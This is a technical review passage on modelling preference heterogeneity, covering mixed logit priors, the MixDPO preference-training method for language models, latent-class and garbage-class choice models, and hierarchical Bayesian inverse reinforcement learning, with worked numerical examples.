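McFadden and Train prove that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Analysts often cite the theorem as a reason to trust the model, but it allows them to build as many new variables as necessary, such as squares and products, from the features of the options and the characteristics of the people. McFadden and Train point out that the theorem doesn't specify which variables or population distribution to use, or guarantee that the data can identify the resulting model.

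Most researchers use a version in which utility is a weighted sum of a short list of features. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) explains that this restriction makes the model easier to identify, but also means the approximation theorem no longer applies. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) derive the exact condition under which random-coefficient models can approximate every random utility model. They applied their methods to real data and found that the approximation errors could be large.

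Even where the theorem applies, it is about how well the model reproduces choices, not whether its parameters describe tastes. A flexible enough model can fit choices that vary for reasons other than taste. McFadden and Train say that the random weights may represent differences in taste or may just be a flexible way of approximating choice probabilities.

McFadden and Train's own application shows how hard it can be to tell whether an estimated spread reflects differences in taste. In the survey they use, 4,654 Californians each chose among six vehicles with different fuels, sizes and prices. The weight on luggage space has an estimated mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 6.0. If these numbers described tastes, 39% of respondents would prefer *less* luggage space. McFadden and Train think the estimated spreads are so large that they probably also capture correlations between the hidden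 terms of similar vehicles. For instance, roomy vehicles may share some unrecorded attraction that makes their utilities rise and fall together. Repeated choices from each respondent would help to distinguish such correlations from differences in taste.

### When the prior creates heterogeneity

The Bayesian sampler needs a prior for Σ, usually the inverse Wishart distribution because it makes the covariance update easy to compute. Akinc and Vandebroek identify two problems with it. The common versions put very little probability on variances near zero, so they bias variance estimates upwards when people have similar tastes. They also link variances to correlations, so that a large spread in tastes tends to come with correlations near 1 or −1.

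To measure the effect, Akinc and Vandebroek simulated 200 people, each with six weights, who each made 18 choices among three options. The true variance of the weights ranged from 0.25 to 4 across scenarios, with ten data sets per scenario. They fitted the model with 15 priors: six versions of the inverse Wishart, four that set the standard deviations and correlations separately, two scaled versions of the inverse Wishart, and three versions of the Huang half-t prior, which allows standard deviations close to zero.

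Four of the six inverse Wishart priors did well when the true variance was large but badly when it was small. A fifth, designed for small variances, worked only when the true spread fell within its narrow range. The more flexible priors gave good estimates in most scenarios. In almost every case, even a badly chosen prior gave more accurate estimates of Σ than simulated maximum likelihood with 1,000 draws.

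Akinc and Vandebroek plot the errors without tabulating them, but a rough calculation shows how large the distortion can be. One common inverse Wishart prior for six weights works roughly like adding ten imaginary people whose weights have a variance of 1. If the 200 real people have a true variance of 0.25, and the analyst knew their weights exactly, the estimate would be (200 × 0.25 + 10)/203 = 0.30. In practice, the sampler draws those weights from a population distribution that is already too wide, which widens the next estimate further.

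With a sampling variance of 0.25 per weight, as in the 20-choice example, the estimated variance across people is about 0.37 when the true variance is 0.25. If all 200 people were identical, the estimate would be about 0.22, a standard deviation of 0.47. That is almost the 0.5 from fitting each person separately, so the prior undoes most of the benefit of the hierarchical model. Even with 2,000 identical people, the estimated standard deviation would be about 0.28.

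In the simulations, the prior hardly affected the accuracy of the individual weights, so checking how well the model estimates or predicts individuals may not reveal the problem. Akinc and Vandebroek recommend fitting the model with several priors and comparing the results. Bansal and colleagues adopted the half-t prior because of these findings.

### Mixed logit in language-model training

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies mixed logit to the training of language models. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a fixed reference model. The probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another then follows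 the logit rule, with the same scale λ for every comparison. MixDPO instead gives λ a lognormal or gamma distribution, which keeps it positive, and learns that distribution along with the language model.

Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three data sets. PRISM contains judgements from more than 1,500 annotators, many of them about values or controversial topics. Community Alignment drew on 3,196 annotators from different cultures, although the experiments use only its English examples. Anthropic HH relied on about 115 crowd workers judging helpfulness and harmlessness. For 425 test examples from each data set, GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often it favoured the trained model:

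| Data set and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

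The paper's headline result is the gamma version's gain of 11.2 points on PRISM, but the same version loses 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The paper's appendix also reports different win rates for the same settings, with a PRISM gain of only 5.3 points. In the appendix, a lognormal distribution kept fixed throughout training reached 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia, compared with 61.0% for the learned version at the paper's preferred learning rate. The improvement may therefore not come from learning the spread.

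Imai and colleagues also propose the learned variance of λ as a measure of how much preferences differ within a data set. It falls quickly during training on Anthropic HH and stays higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, which would be expected if their annotators are more diverse. But the variance depends partly on the average of λ, which is also lower on Anthropic HH. If every value of λ halved, the variance would fall by three-quarters even though the relative differences stayed the same.

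A more basic problem is that the fitted spread describes variation across comparisons rather than across people. Imai and colleagues call λ "rater-specific", but their formula averages over it separately for each comparison and doesn't include which annotator made which choice. It therefore can't distinguish between some annotators being consistently more decisive than others and every annotator finding some questions easier than others.

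The spread of λ is hard to estimate, even as a description of comparisons. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 and the reward difference is 2. The average probability of preferring the better answer is 79%, but a fixed λ of 1 gives the same probability with a reward difference of 1.3. Because training adjusts the rewards too, we can't distinguish these explanations from a single comparison and have to look at how rewards fit together across many.

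The standard mixed logit multiplies the probabilities of all of an annotator's choices before averaging over λ. Doing so here would make the spread of λ measure how much annotators differ in how decisively they choose. It would still not measure differences in what they want, because a positive λ gives everyone the same ranking of answers. If half the annotators firmly preferred one answer and half the other, the model would estimate that the two answers were about equally good.

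## Latent-class models: dividing people into types

A latent-class model replaces the smooth population distribution of the usual mixed logit with a few types of people, called classes. Everyone in a class has the same preference weights. Customers choosing an electricity supplier, for example, might divide into bargain hunters and people who will pay more for a local company. The classes are latent because the analyst can't observe who belongs to which and has to infer it from people's choices. Marketing researchers developed these models in the late 1980s to find groups of similar consumers, as Vij and Krueger (2017) recount in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*.

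### The likelihood and the class probabilities

Each class c has a set of weights β_c and a share of the population π_c. The probability of a person's whole sequence of choices is

P(sequence) = Σ_c π_c × [P(choice 1 | β_c) × … × P(choice T | β_c)]

This is the mixed logit formula with a sum over classes in place of the integral, so it needs no simulation. But the number of parameters grows quickly. A model with five classes and six features has 30 weights and four free shares, since the five shares must sum to one.

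Given the weights and shares, Bayes' rule converts a person's choices into class probabilities:

P(class c | choices) = π_c × P(choices | β_c) / P(sequence)

Suppose there are two equally large classes with weights of +1 and −1, and option A has one more unit of the feature than option B. Members of the first class choose A 73.1% of the time, and members of the second choose it 26.9% of the time. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds of belonging to the first class by 0.731/0.269 = 2.72, and each choice of B divides them by the same number. Someone who picks A in 7 of 10 choices has four more As than Bs, so the odds that she belongs to the first class are 2.72⁴, or 55 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98.

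### Expectation-maximisation

To calculate class probabilities the analyst needs the weights, and to estimate the weights it would help to know who is in which class. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two. Pacifico and Yoo, in *lclogit*, a paper on software for these models, describe the steps:

1. Split the people at random into as many groups as there are classes, fit an ordinary logit to each group, and use the results as starting weights. Start with equal shares.
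2. Calculate every person's class probabilities from the current weights and shares.
3. Re-estimate each class's weights by fitting a logit to everyone's choices, counting each person in proportion to her probability of belonging to that class.
4. Set each class's share to the average of its class probabilities across people.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood hardly improves.

For example, if three people picked A 9, 7 and 2 times out of 10, and the two classes start with weights of +1 and −1, their probabilities of belonging to the first class are 0.9997, 0.98 and 0.002. Weighting each person's choices by these probabilities gives the first class about 15.9 choices of A and 4.0 of B, so its new weight is ln(15.9/4.0) = 1.39. The same calculation gives −1.33 for the second class, and the shares become 66% and 34%.

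No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local peak, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. The classes also never separate if they start with the same weights, because everyone then gets the same class probabilities and step 3 returns identical weights for both classes. As with the mixed logit, analysts therefore run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

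### How many choices it takes to place a person

Wu and Daziano (2023), in *On Assignment to Classes in Latent Class Logit Models*, measured how often the class probabilities put people in the right class. They simulated 1,000 people choosing among three options. A quarter had a weight of −2 on the main feature, half had 0 and a quarter had 2, with smaller differences on a second feature. They repeated this 300 times for each number of choices and assigned each person to her most probable class:

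| Choices per person | People in the right class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 50 | 99% |

With one choice per person, the method is barely more accurate than putting everyone in the largest class, which would be right half the time. Accuracy dips at 20 choices, which is odd because more data should help. Some runs may have stopped at a local maximum or returned the classes in a different order. Estimating the class shares takes much less data. With five choices per person, the estimates were already within about two percentage points of the truth.

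Analysts can average the class weights using each person's class probabilities instead of assigning each person to one class. In the example with weights of +1 and −1, someone who picks A 7 times in 10 gets an estimate of 0.96. Someone who picks it 5 times gets 0, although nobody in the model has a weight of 0. That estimate reflects uncertainty about the person's class, but an analyst could easily misread it as indifference.

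In *Individual-specific point and interval conditional estimates of latent class logit parameters*, Sarrias and Daziano (2018) studied these averages in simulations. As the number of choices per person grew, the distribution of the estimates converged on the true distribution of weights. They concluded that accurate individual estimates and correct assignment are possible only with many choices per person.

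Sarrias and Daziano also compared two ways of calculating standard errors for each person's estimate. An interval for one person has to allow for error in the estimated class weights and shares, and for uncertainty about which class the person belongs to. The Krinsky-Robb method does so by drawing many plausible sets of weights and shares and recalculating the person's estimate with each set. In Wu and Daziano's simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true weight almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than they needed to be.

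### Why confident assignment is no evidence of classes

These simulations all start from a population that really has classes, but the class probabilities can look just as decisive when the population has none. Suppose an analyst applies the classes with weights of +1 and −1 to people who are indifferent and choose at random. By chance, 34% of these people will pick the same option at least 7 times in 10, and the formula will assign each of them to a class with a probability of at least 0.98.

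Fitting the model to enough indifferent people would expose this mistake, because both estimated weights would be near zero. A smooth spread of real preferences is harder to distinguish from separate types. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so there are no types. With ten choices per person, the best-fitting two-class model still has two equally sized classes, with weights of about +0.83 and −0.83. Each person's highest class probability then averages 0.88 across people, close to the 0.90 expected if the population really consisted of those two classes.

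Pacifico and Yoo use this average to measure how well their model separates people. In their example, 100 customers each made up to 12 choices among four electricity suppliers, and a five-class model gave an average of 0.96, which they take to mean that the model distinguishes different patterns of taste very well. But a high average shows only that the fitted classes are far apart relative to the noise in each person's choices. *Does group based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories* uses simulated data to show that models that sort people by how they change over time can find spurious groups. It also questions whether average class probabilities guard against this.

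### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never makes the best possible fit worse, so the likelihood alone can't settle how many to use. Most analysts use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = −2 ln L + m ln N

Here L is the likelihood, m the number of parameters and N the number of people. The analyst fits the model with two classes, then three, and so on, and picks the number with the lowest BIC. The related CAIC adds one more point per parameter. The two criteria disagree about the electricity customers, as these figures from Pacifico and Yoo show:

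| Classes | Log-likelihood | BIC | CAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1084.6 | 2307.3 | 2337.3 |
| 5 | −1039.8 | 2254.5 | **2292.5** |
| 6 | −1027.6 | 2267.1 | 2313.1 |
| 7 | −1000.0 | **2248.6** | 2302.6 |
| 8 | −987.7 | 2261.0 | 2323.0 |

Pacifico and Yoo continue with five classes to save space. The BIC is lowest at seven, but that result is fragile. If N is the number of choices (1,195) instead of the number of people, the penalty is heavier and the BIC is also lowest at five. In addition, each fit used only one random start, so it may have stopped at a local peak of the likelihood. The sixth class improves the log-likelihood by 12 and the seventh by 28. A six-class solution with a log-likelihood 10 points higher would have had the lowest BIC of all.

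Analysts can also fit the model to some of the people and calculate the likelihood of the others' choices. A class that only fits chance patterns will make these predictions worse. Wu and Daziano say this kind of cross-validation is common in machine learning but not traditional in choice modelling. Another check is whether the same classes, with similar weights and shares, reappear when the model is fitted from different starting values and to different subsets of the data. Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén (2007), in *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis*, note that no single criterion is commonly accepted.

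All of these methods can reject a class that appears in the sample only by chance, but none of them shows that classes exist. In large samples from the normal population above, which has no classes, the two-class model would reliably return weights near +0.83 and −0.83 and predict new people's choices much better than a one-class model.

### How a smooth spread becomes more and more classes

If the population really consists of a limited number of types, the BIC usually finds that number when there is enough data. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) proves that, in a model of people moving between states over time, the probability that the BIC chooses the true number of types approaches 1 as the sample grows.

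When preferences vary smoothly, the number of classes depends on the sample size instead. In the normal population with ten choices per person, a third class improves the log-likelihood by about 0.024 per person on average. It adds two parameters, a weight and a share, so it lowers the BIC once the total improvement exceeds ln N, which happens at around 200 people. A fourth class improves the fit much less, so it lowers the BIC only with several thousand people. A researcher who sampled that many people would report four types, while one who sampled 100 from the same population would report two.

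A model with too few classes also understates variation, because it gives everyone in a class the same weight even though they differ. The true variance in this population is 1. Two classes at +0.83 and −0.83 have a variance of 0.70, and the best three-class model has a variance of about 0.92.

Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) measured both effects for models of how people change over time. Researchers often interpret the classes in these models as literal subpopulations, although a main argument for the method is that classes can approximate continuous differences. In simulations reported in the online appendix, two traits varied continuously across people. The BIC selected four classes with 250 people, six with 500 and seven with 1,000. With 250 people, the classes reproduced 95% of the variance in the first trait but only 47% in the second. With 500 people, these figures rose to 97%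 and 73%.

Small errors in the model have a similar effect. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) considers Bayesian models that estimate the number of classes along with the other parameters. If the assumed distribution within each class is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of classes falls to zero as data accumulate, because the model keeps adding classes to correct the remaining misfit. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) cautions against measuring heterogeneity by the estimated number of classes without considering such errors.

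Vij and Krueger report that most latent-class choice models use only three or four classes, partly because larger models are hard to estimate. They cite the objection that so few classes may miss much of the variation in preferences. This matters less to an analyst who wants to approximate the distribution of preferences than to one who wants to name the types. Greene shows the difference with 1,000 simulated numbers, 70% from a lopsided distribution with a mean of 5 and 30% from a normal distribution with a mean of 3. A mixture of two normal distributions fits the overall shape closely, but one component has a mean of 7.1 and a share of 29%, and the other has a mean of 3.3 and a share of 71%, so neither matches a real group.

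Lubke and Neale warn that researchers who consider only latent-class models may extract too many classes when the real differences are continuous. Fitting a continuous mixed logit to the same choices at least lets researchers compare the latent-class model with an alternative.

### A class for random responders

Some survey respondents click through without reading the questions, and a standard mixed logit can only treat them as people with unusual tastes. Jonker (2024), in *Fitting garbage class mixed logit models in Stata*, describes a model that puts them in a separate class. Respondents in the main class have normally distributed weights, as in an ordinary mixed logit. Those in the "garbage class" have weights of zero on everything, so they choose at random. *The Garbage Class Mixed Logit Model* (2022) introduced the method as an alternative to screening respondents by hand.

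Jonker applies it to 750 people from a commercial survey panel, who each made 13 choices between two tests used in prescribing antibiotics. The tests differed in speed, convenience and how much confidence they offered. Jonker fitted the garbage-class model twice, with a prior probability of 50% and then 20% that a respondent belonged to the garbage class:

| | Standard mixed logit | Garbage class, 50% prior | Garbage class, 20% prior |
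|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated garbage share | none | 34% | 28% |
| Mean weight on speed | 1.23 | 3.06 | 2.49 |
| Standard deviation of that weight | 1.13 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| Implied share preferring a slower test | 14% | 3% | 3% |
| Correlation of speed and convenience weights | 0.23 | −0.69 | −0.70 |

The standard model implies that one person in seven wants slower results, which is hard to believe. Adding the garbage class cuts this share to 3% and reduces the standard deviation of the speed weight from 92% of its mean to just over half. It also reverses the sign of the correlation between the weights on speed and convenience. Mixing people whose weights are all zero with people who care about several features makes those weights appear positively correlated, even if, among people who read the questions, those who care more about one feature care less about another.

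The estimated share depends on the prior because the model has to infer each person's class from her own 13 choices. Changing the prior lowers the expected number of people in the garbage class by about 49. Jonker says that commercial samples commonly contain 10–25% low-quality respondents, so both estimates are relatively high. The panel may have been unusually careless, or the class may include some people with weak preferences.

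A simplified version of the model shows how easily that can happen. Suppose everyone in the main class has a weight of 2, the two classes are equally likely beforehand, and each person makes 13 choices between options that differ by one unit. Anyone who picks the better option nine times or fewer is then more likely to belong to the garbage class than to the main class. Classifying people this way puts 95% of random responders in the garbage class and only 6% of people with a weight of 2. But it also puts 48% of people with a weight of 1 and 79% of those with a weight of 0.5 there, even though they do have a preference. If the main class had a spread of weights, like Jonker's, fewer of these people would be misclassified, depending on how much of the distribution lies near zero.

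The garbage class therefore works best when attentive people have strong preferences and make many choices. Larger differences between the options also help. A person with a weight of 0.5 picks the better option 62% of the time when it is one unit better and 92% of the time when it is five units better, while a random responder picks it 50% of the time in both cases.

Such questions cannot separate a random responder from an attentive person who is indifferent, because both produce the same pattern of choices. Some attentive people may well be close to indifferent. *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity* (2025) allows for people who care little about either cost or quality. Leaving these people out changes the estimated average. If a fifth of the population is indifferent and the rest have an average weight of 2, the population average is 1.6, but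 a model that discards the indifferent as random responders will estimate 2. Researchers need evidence from outside the choices to tell the two groups apart, such as response times or questions that check whether people read the instructions.

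## Hierarchical Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The models described so far assume that one choice, such as picking a medical test or an electricity supplier, does not affect the options available in the next. When each choice changes what the person can do next, as in driving or walking across a room, researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the person's rewards from their behavior. A hierarchical Bayesian version separates real differences in rewards between people from estimation noise, much as a mixed logit does for tastes. In the titles of IRL papers, however, "hierarchical" often refers to planning. For example, Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the layers in a person's plans, not differences between people.

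### Three levels

The model describes a population, the people in it and their actions:

1. **Population.** One distribution describes how rewards vary across people, and another describes how choice noise varies.
2. **Demonstrator.** Each person m, whom the IRL literature calls a demonstrator, has a reward function r_m and a scale λ_m drawn from these distributions.
3. **Actions.** In each state s, the person chooses an action a by the logit rule, using long-run values in place of utilities:

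P(a | s) = exp(λ_m Q_m(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(λ_m Q_m(s, b))

Here Q_m(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s under the reward r_m, and the sum runs over the actions b available in state s. The probability of a demonstration is the product of the action probabilities over its steps. As in the mixed logit, the analyst averages that product over all the rewards and scales the person might have.

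### Values that depend on a plan

When people make a sequence of choices, the analyst has to work out what each action leads to, whereas a survey lists each option's features. Suppose a person is either at home or at the office, and in each period she can stay or travel to the other place. She earns a reward of w for each period that begins at the office and nothing for a period that begins at home. Each period of delay halves a reward's value (a discount factor of 0.5).

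At home, staying and travelling both earn nothing immediately, but travelling lets her start the next period at the office. Starting a period there is worth w more than starting it at home, since she can reach the same two places from either. That advantage comes one period later, so the long-run value of travelling is 0.5w higher than that of staying. With w = 1 and a scale of 1, she travels 62% of the time, whereas a model without planning would predict 50%.

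The delay also makes her choices less informative. Twenty such choices give a standard error of about 0.92 for w, compared with 0.50 when the reward was immediate. The sampling variance is more than three times as large, so identical commuters would appear to differ more than the identical people in the 20-choice example.

Real problems have many more states, and the analyst must solve the planning problem again for each reward the algorithm tries. According to Rawat and Rust, one round of a standard method takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states. A hierarchical model multiplies this computation by the number of people. Methods also differ in how they treat the person's later choices. The original Bayesian IRL calculates values as if she will choose perfectly from the next step on, while maximum-entropy IRL and the econometricians' models allow for randomness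 in her later choices too. The two approaches give the same result for the commuter but not in general.

A person's actions provide little information about rewards in states that the person never visits. If a driver passes a side road 20 times without taking it, its long-run value is probably lower than that of the main road, but it is hard to tell by how much. With a scale of 1, the probability that she ignores the road all 20 times is 70% if the gap in value is 4 and 99% if it is 8. The rewards of the places beyond the road are even less certain, because they affect her choices only through the value of the road as a whole.

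A hierarchical model fills such gaps from the population distribution. Two drivers who both avoid the side road will get similar estimates for the places beyond it, even if one finds them mildly dull and the other hates them. The population estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and on the drivers who do go there, who probably like those places more than average.

### Rewards and noise from one population

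Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the three-level model in full. They assume that a person's rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 across states, and draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares of a whole. The scale follows a gamma distribution. Their simplest algorithm works by trial and error:

1. Draw a candidate population, consisting of a distribution of rewards and a distribution of scales, from a top-level prior.
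2. Draw a reward and a scale for each demonstrator from that candidate population.
3. Solve the planning problem for each reward, and calculate the probability of the actions the demonstrator actually took.
4. Multiply these probabilities across demonstrators to get the candidate's weight.
5. Repeat many times and divide each weight by the total.

The weighted candidates approximate the posterior distribution of the population, and the weighted average of a person's drawn rewards is her posterior mean. But a candidate gets a large weight only if its draws suit every demonstrator. If one draw in ten suits any given person, only one candidate in 10²⁰ suits everyone in a group of 20. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also use a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which works like the updates of each person's weights in the Bayesian mixed logit.

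They find the logit rule itself hard to justify and propose an alternative based on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. The analyst first infers which policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) could plausibly have produced the recorded actions. For each policy and each candidate reward, the analyst calculates the loss, which is the policy's largest shortfall in long-run value, across all states, relative to the best policy for that reward. The analyst also sets a prior on how large the loss is likely to be.

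For example, suppose a policy has losses of 0, 0.5 and 2 under three candidate rewards that are equally plausible beforehand, and the prior on the tolerated loss is exponential with a mean of 1. The tolerated loss has a 39% chance of being below 0.5, in which case only the first reward qualifies. It has a 47% chance of being between 0.5 and 2, in which case the first two rewards share the probability equally, and a 14% chance of being above 2, in which case all three do. Adding up the shares gives the rewards probabilities of 67%, 28% and 5%. In a test with five states, this method was much more efficient than the trial-and-error algorithm when demonstrations were long, because it samples policies that already fit the actions.

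### A test on simulated demonstrators

In their main experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf generated random environments, drew a population distribution, and drew a reward for each task from it. They then simulated one 50-step demonstration per task, with an inverse temperature between 2 and 8. The same mathematics applies whether the tasks are one person's 20 goals or the separate goals of 20 people. The researchers compared their hierarchical sampler with a flat one, which assumes that all demonstrations share a single reward, and with several earlier IRL methods.

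With 20 tasks, the flat sampler found policies that did better than the noisy demonstrators, and the hierarchical sampler's policies did clearly better still. As the number of tasks grew, with the inverse temperature held at 8, the hierarchical sampler improved while the flat one slowly got worse. The flat model uses complete pooling, so each new task with a different reward pulled its single estimate further from the rewards of the other tasks.

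Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf take the improvement as a sign that their model estimated the distribution of tasks well. But they measured policy loss, which is the long-run value lost by acting on the recovered reward instead of the true one. They did not measure how well the model recovered the between-person variance, and a model can have low policy loss while estimating that variance badly. In the commuter example, the best policy for anyone with a positive w is to go to the office and stay there. If the true values of w ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, a model that gave everyone a w of 1 would have no policy loss, and neither would one whose estimates ranged from 0.1 to 10.

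### Mixtures of intentions

Other researchers replace the continuous distribution of rewards with a few types, as in a latent-class model. Babes and colleagues did this in *Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions* (2011). They define an intention as a reward function that several demonstrations may share, and the analyst sets the number of intentions in advance. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes how the method sorts demonstrations by expectation-maximisation and fits each cluster's reward by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the reward in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. The fitting step is much slower than an ordinary logit because each adjustment requires computing a new plan.

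Choi and Kim (2012) infer the number of intentions from the data by combining Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process. Under this prior, each new demonstration joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant called the concentration. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to rewards represented by neural networks.

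The analyst no longer has to choose the number of types, but must still choose a prior that makes some numbers more probable than others. With a concentration of 1, the prior mean is about 5 clusters for 100 demonstrations and 7.5 for 1,000. The prior therefore adds to the tendency of latent-class models to find more types in larger samples.

Clustering demonstrations may put the same person in several clusters. Someone who drives to work on Monday and to the hospital on Tuesday has two intentions but may have the same preferences on both days. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) even lets the intention switch during a single demonstration. As with survey answers, researchers need several demonstrations from each person to separate lasting differences between people from what they happened to be doing that day. The model also needs one level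 for the person and another for the occasion.

### A shared goal and separate strategies

People who are trying to do the same thing may still go about it differently. Tennis players all want to win the point, but some rush to the net and others wait at the baseline. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward behind each strategy i as a sum:

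reward_i = task reward + α_i × strategy reward_i

All the demonstrations help determine the task reward, while each strategy reward depends directly on the demonstrations that use that strategy. The split would be arbitrary without a further rule, because adding an amount to the task reward and subtracting it from every strategy's part leaves the sums unchanged. Chen and colleagues penalize the size of the strategy rewards, which pushes whatever the strategies have in common into the task reward.

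The penalty acts like the population distribution in a hierarchical model because it pulls each strategy towards the shared part. But the researchers choose the weights α_i before training instead of estimating the spread from the data. A stronger penalty makes the strategies look more alike, so the size of the strategy rewards isn't an estimate of heterogeneity.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with 20 artificial strategies, such as holding the pendulum slightly to the left. The recovered task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that fitted a single reward (complete pooling). The strategy rewards had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true strategic preferences, compared with 0.64 when the standard method fitted each strategy separately (no pooling). The second difference is less certain (one-sided p = 0.043).

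Ten students guided a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls, and the robot then learned to return 83% of balls by itself. Each student demonstrated all three strokes (push, slice and topspin) on instruction, and the algorithm received the name of the stroke with each demonstration, so this wasn't a study of individual differences. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their method with one that infers the strategy when labels aren't available. To study how people differ, researchers would also have to let participants choose their own strokes.

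### Different rewards for the same behaviour

All of these methods face the problem that many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe the full set of alternatives. Pick any number c(s) for each state, and change the rewards to

new reward(s, a) = old reward(s, a) + c(s) − γ × expected c(next state)

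where γ is the discount factor. The added terms change the long-run values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Conversely, any two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ in this way, once the scale and discount factor are fixed.

Suppose Anna and Ben both live in the world of the commuter example and behave identically. An algorithm that fits each person separately, from random starting points, could recover these rewards:

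| Situation and action | Anna's reward | Ben's reward | How often both choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| At home, travel to the office | 1 | 0 | 62% |
| At the office, stay | 0 | 1 | 62% |
| At the office, travel home | −1 | 1 | 38% |

Ben seems to enjoy being at the office. Anna seems indifferent to where she is, but likes travelling to the office and dislikes leaving it. Setting c to 0 at home and 2 at the office turns Anna's rewards into Ben's, so data on their choices in this world could never show which description is right. A researcher who calculated the variance of the recovered rewards would find a large difference between two people who behave identically.

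Normalising both people's rewards in the same way removes the false difference. For example, the researcher can set the reward for staying put to 0 in both places. Anna's rewards already meet this condition. Ben's meet it after a change of c = −2 at the office, which makes them identical to Anna's. van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing the weighted average of the rewards for the actions in each state, with any known weights, leaves only one possible reward function.

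The choice of normalisation still affects how large real differences look. The researcher could instead require the rewards of the two actions in each state to average zero. Anna and Ben would again match, but with rewards of 0.25 and −0.25 in place of 1 and −1. In a population of commuters with different values of w, the standard deviation of the reward for travelling to the office would be a quarter as large, even though everyone would behave the same as before. Between-person variances from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same normalisation.

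The normalisation also has to fix the size of the rewards, just as setting the scale to 1 does in a logit model. Making rewards sum to 1, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do, isn't enough. A person with rewards of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for three states and an inverse temperature of 4 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22 and an inverse temperature of 8. Setting the lowest reward to 0 as well would remove this ambiguity.

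A prior can also select one reward function, but it doesn't add information about the person. If behaviour doesn't determine part of the reward, the posterior for that part is the same as the prior. So if the population distribution allows that part to vary between people, the estimated spread comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions, and if it doesn't, the estimate will be the same for everyone.

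*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports Choi and Kim's warning that the posterior mean of a reward function, the usual shrunken estimate, may imply behaviour that conflicts with the demonstrations. The mean includes many rewards that fit the person's actions poorly, and the best policy for an average of rewards may not match the policy the person followed.

Some comparisons between people need no normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that behaviour identifies the difference in long-run value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. For both Anna and Ben, going from home to the office and staying there is worth 1 more than never leaving home. Anna earns 1 for the trip and nothing afterwards. Ben earns nothing at first and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or 1 in total.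 A researcher could measure heterogeneity in these differences instead of in the rewards.

The ambiguity matters again when the environment changes. If the trains stopped running, so that setting off for the office led straight back home, Anna's rewards would predict that she sets off 73% of the time, because she likes the trip itself. Ben's would predict 50%. Normalising both to Anna's version would predict 73% for both, which may be wrong. Rawat and Rust note that a model with the wrong normalisation can fit existing behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in new conditions. Instead of assuming a normalisation, they suggest observing people in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, which identifies their rewards up to a constant. Watching Anna and Ben during a train strike would therefore show which description fits each of them.

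### Individual differences among real people

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied IRL to 25 students walking through a virtual room. The students followed a path on the floor past blue targets and red obstacles. They were told to follow only the path, to follow it and avoid the obstacles, to follow it and collect the targets, or to do all three. Each student crossed the room four times under each instruction, and each crossing gave about 100 data points.

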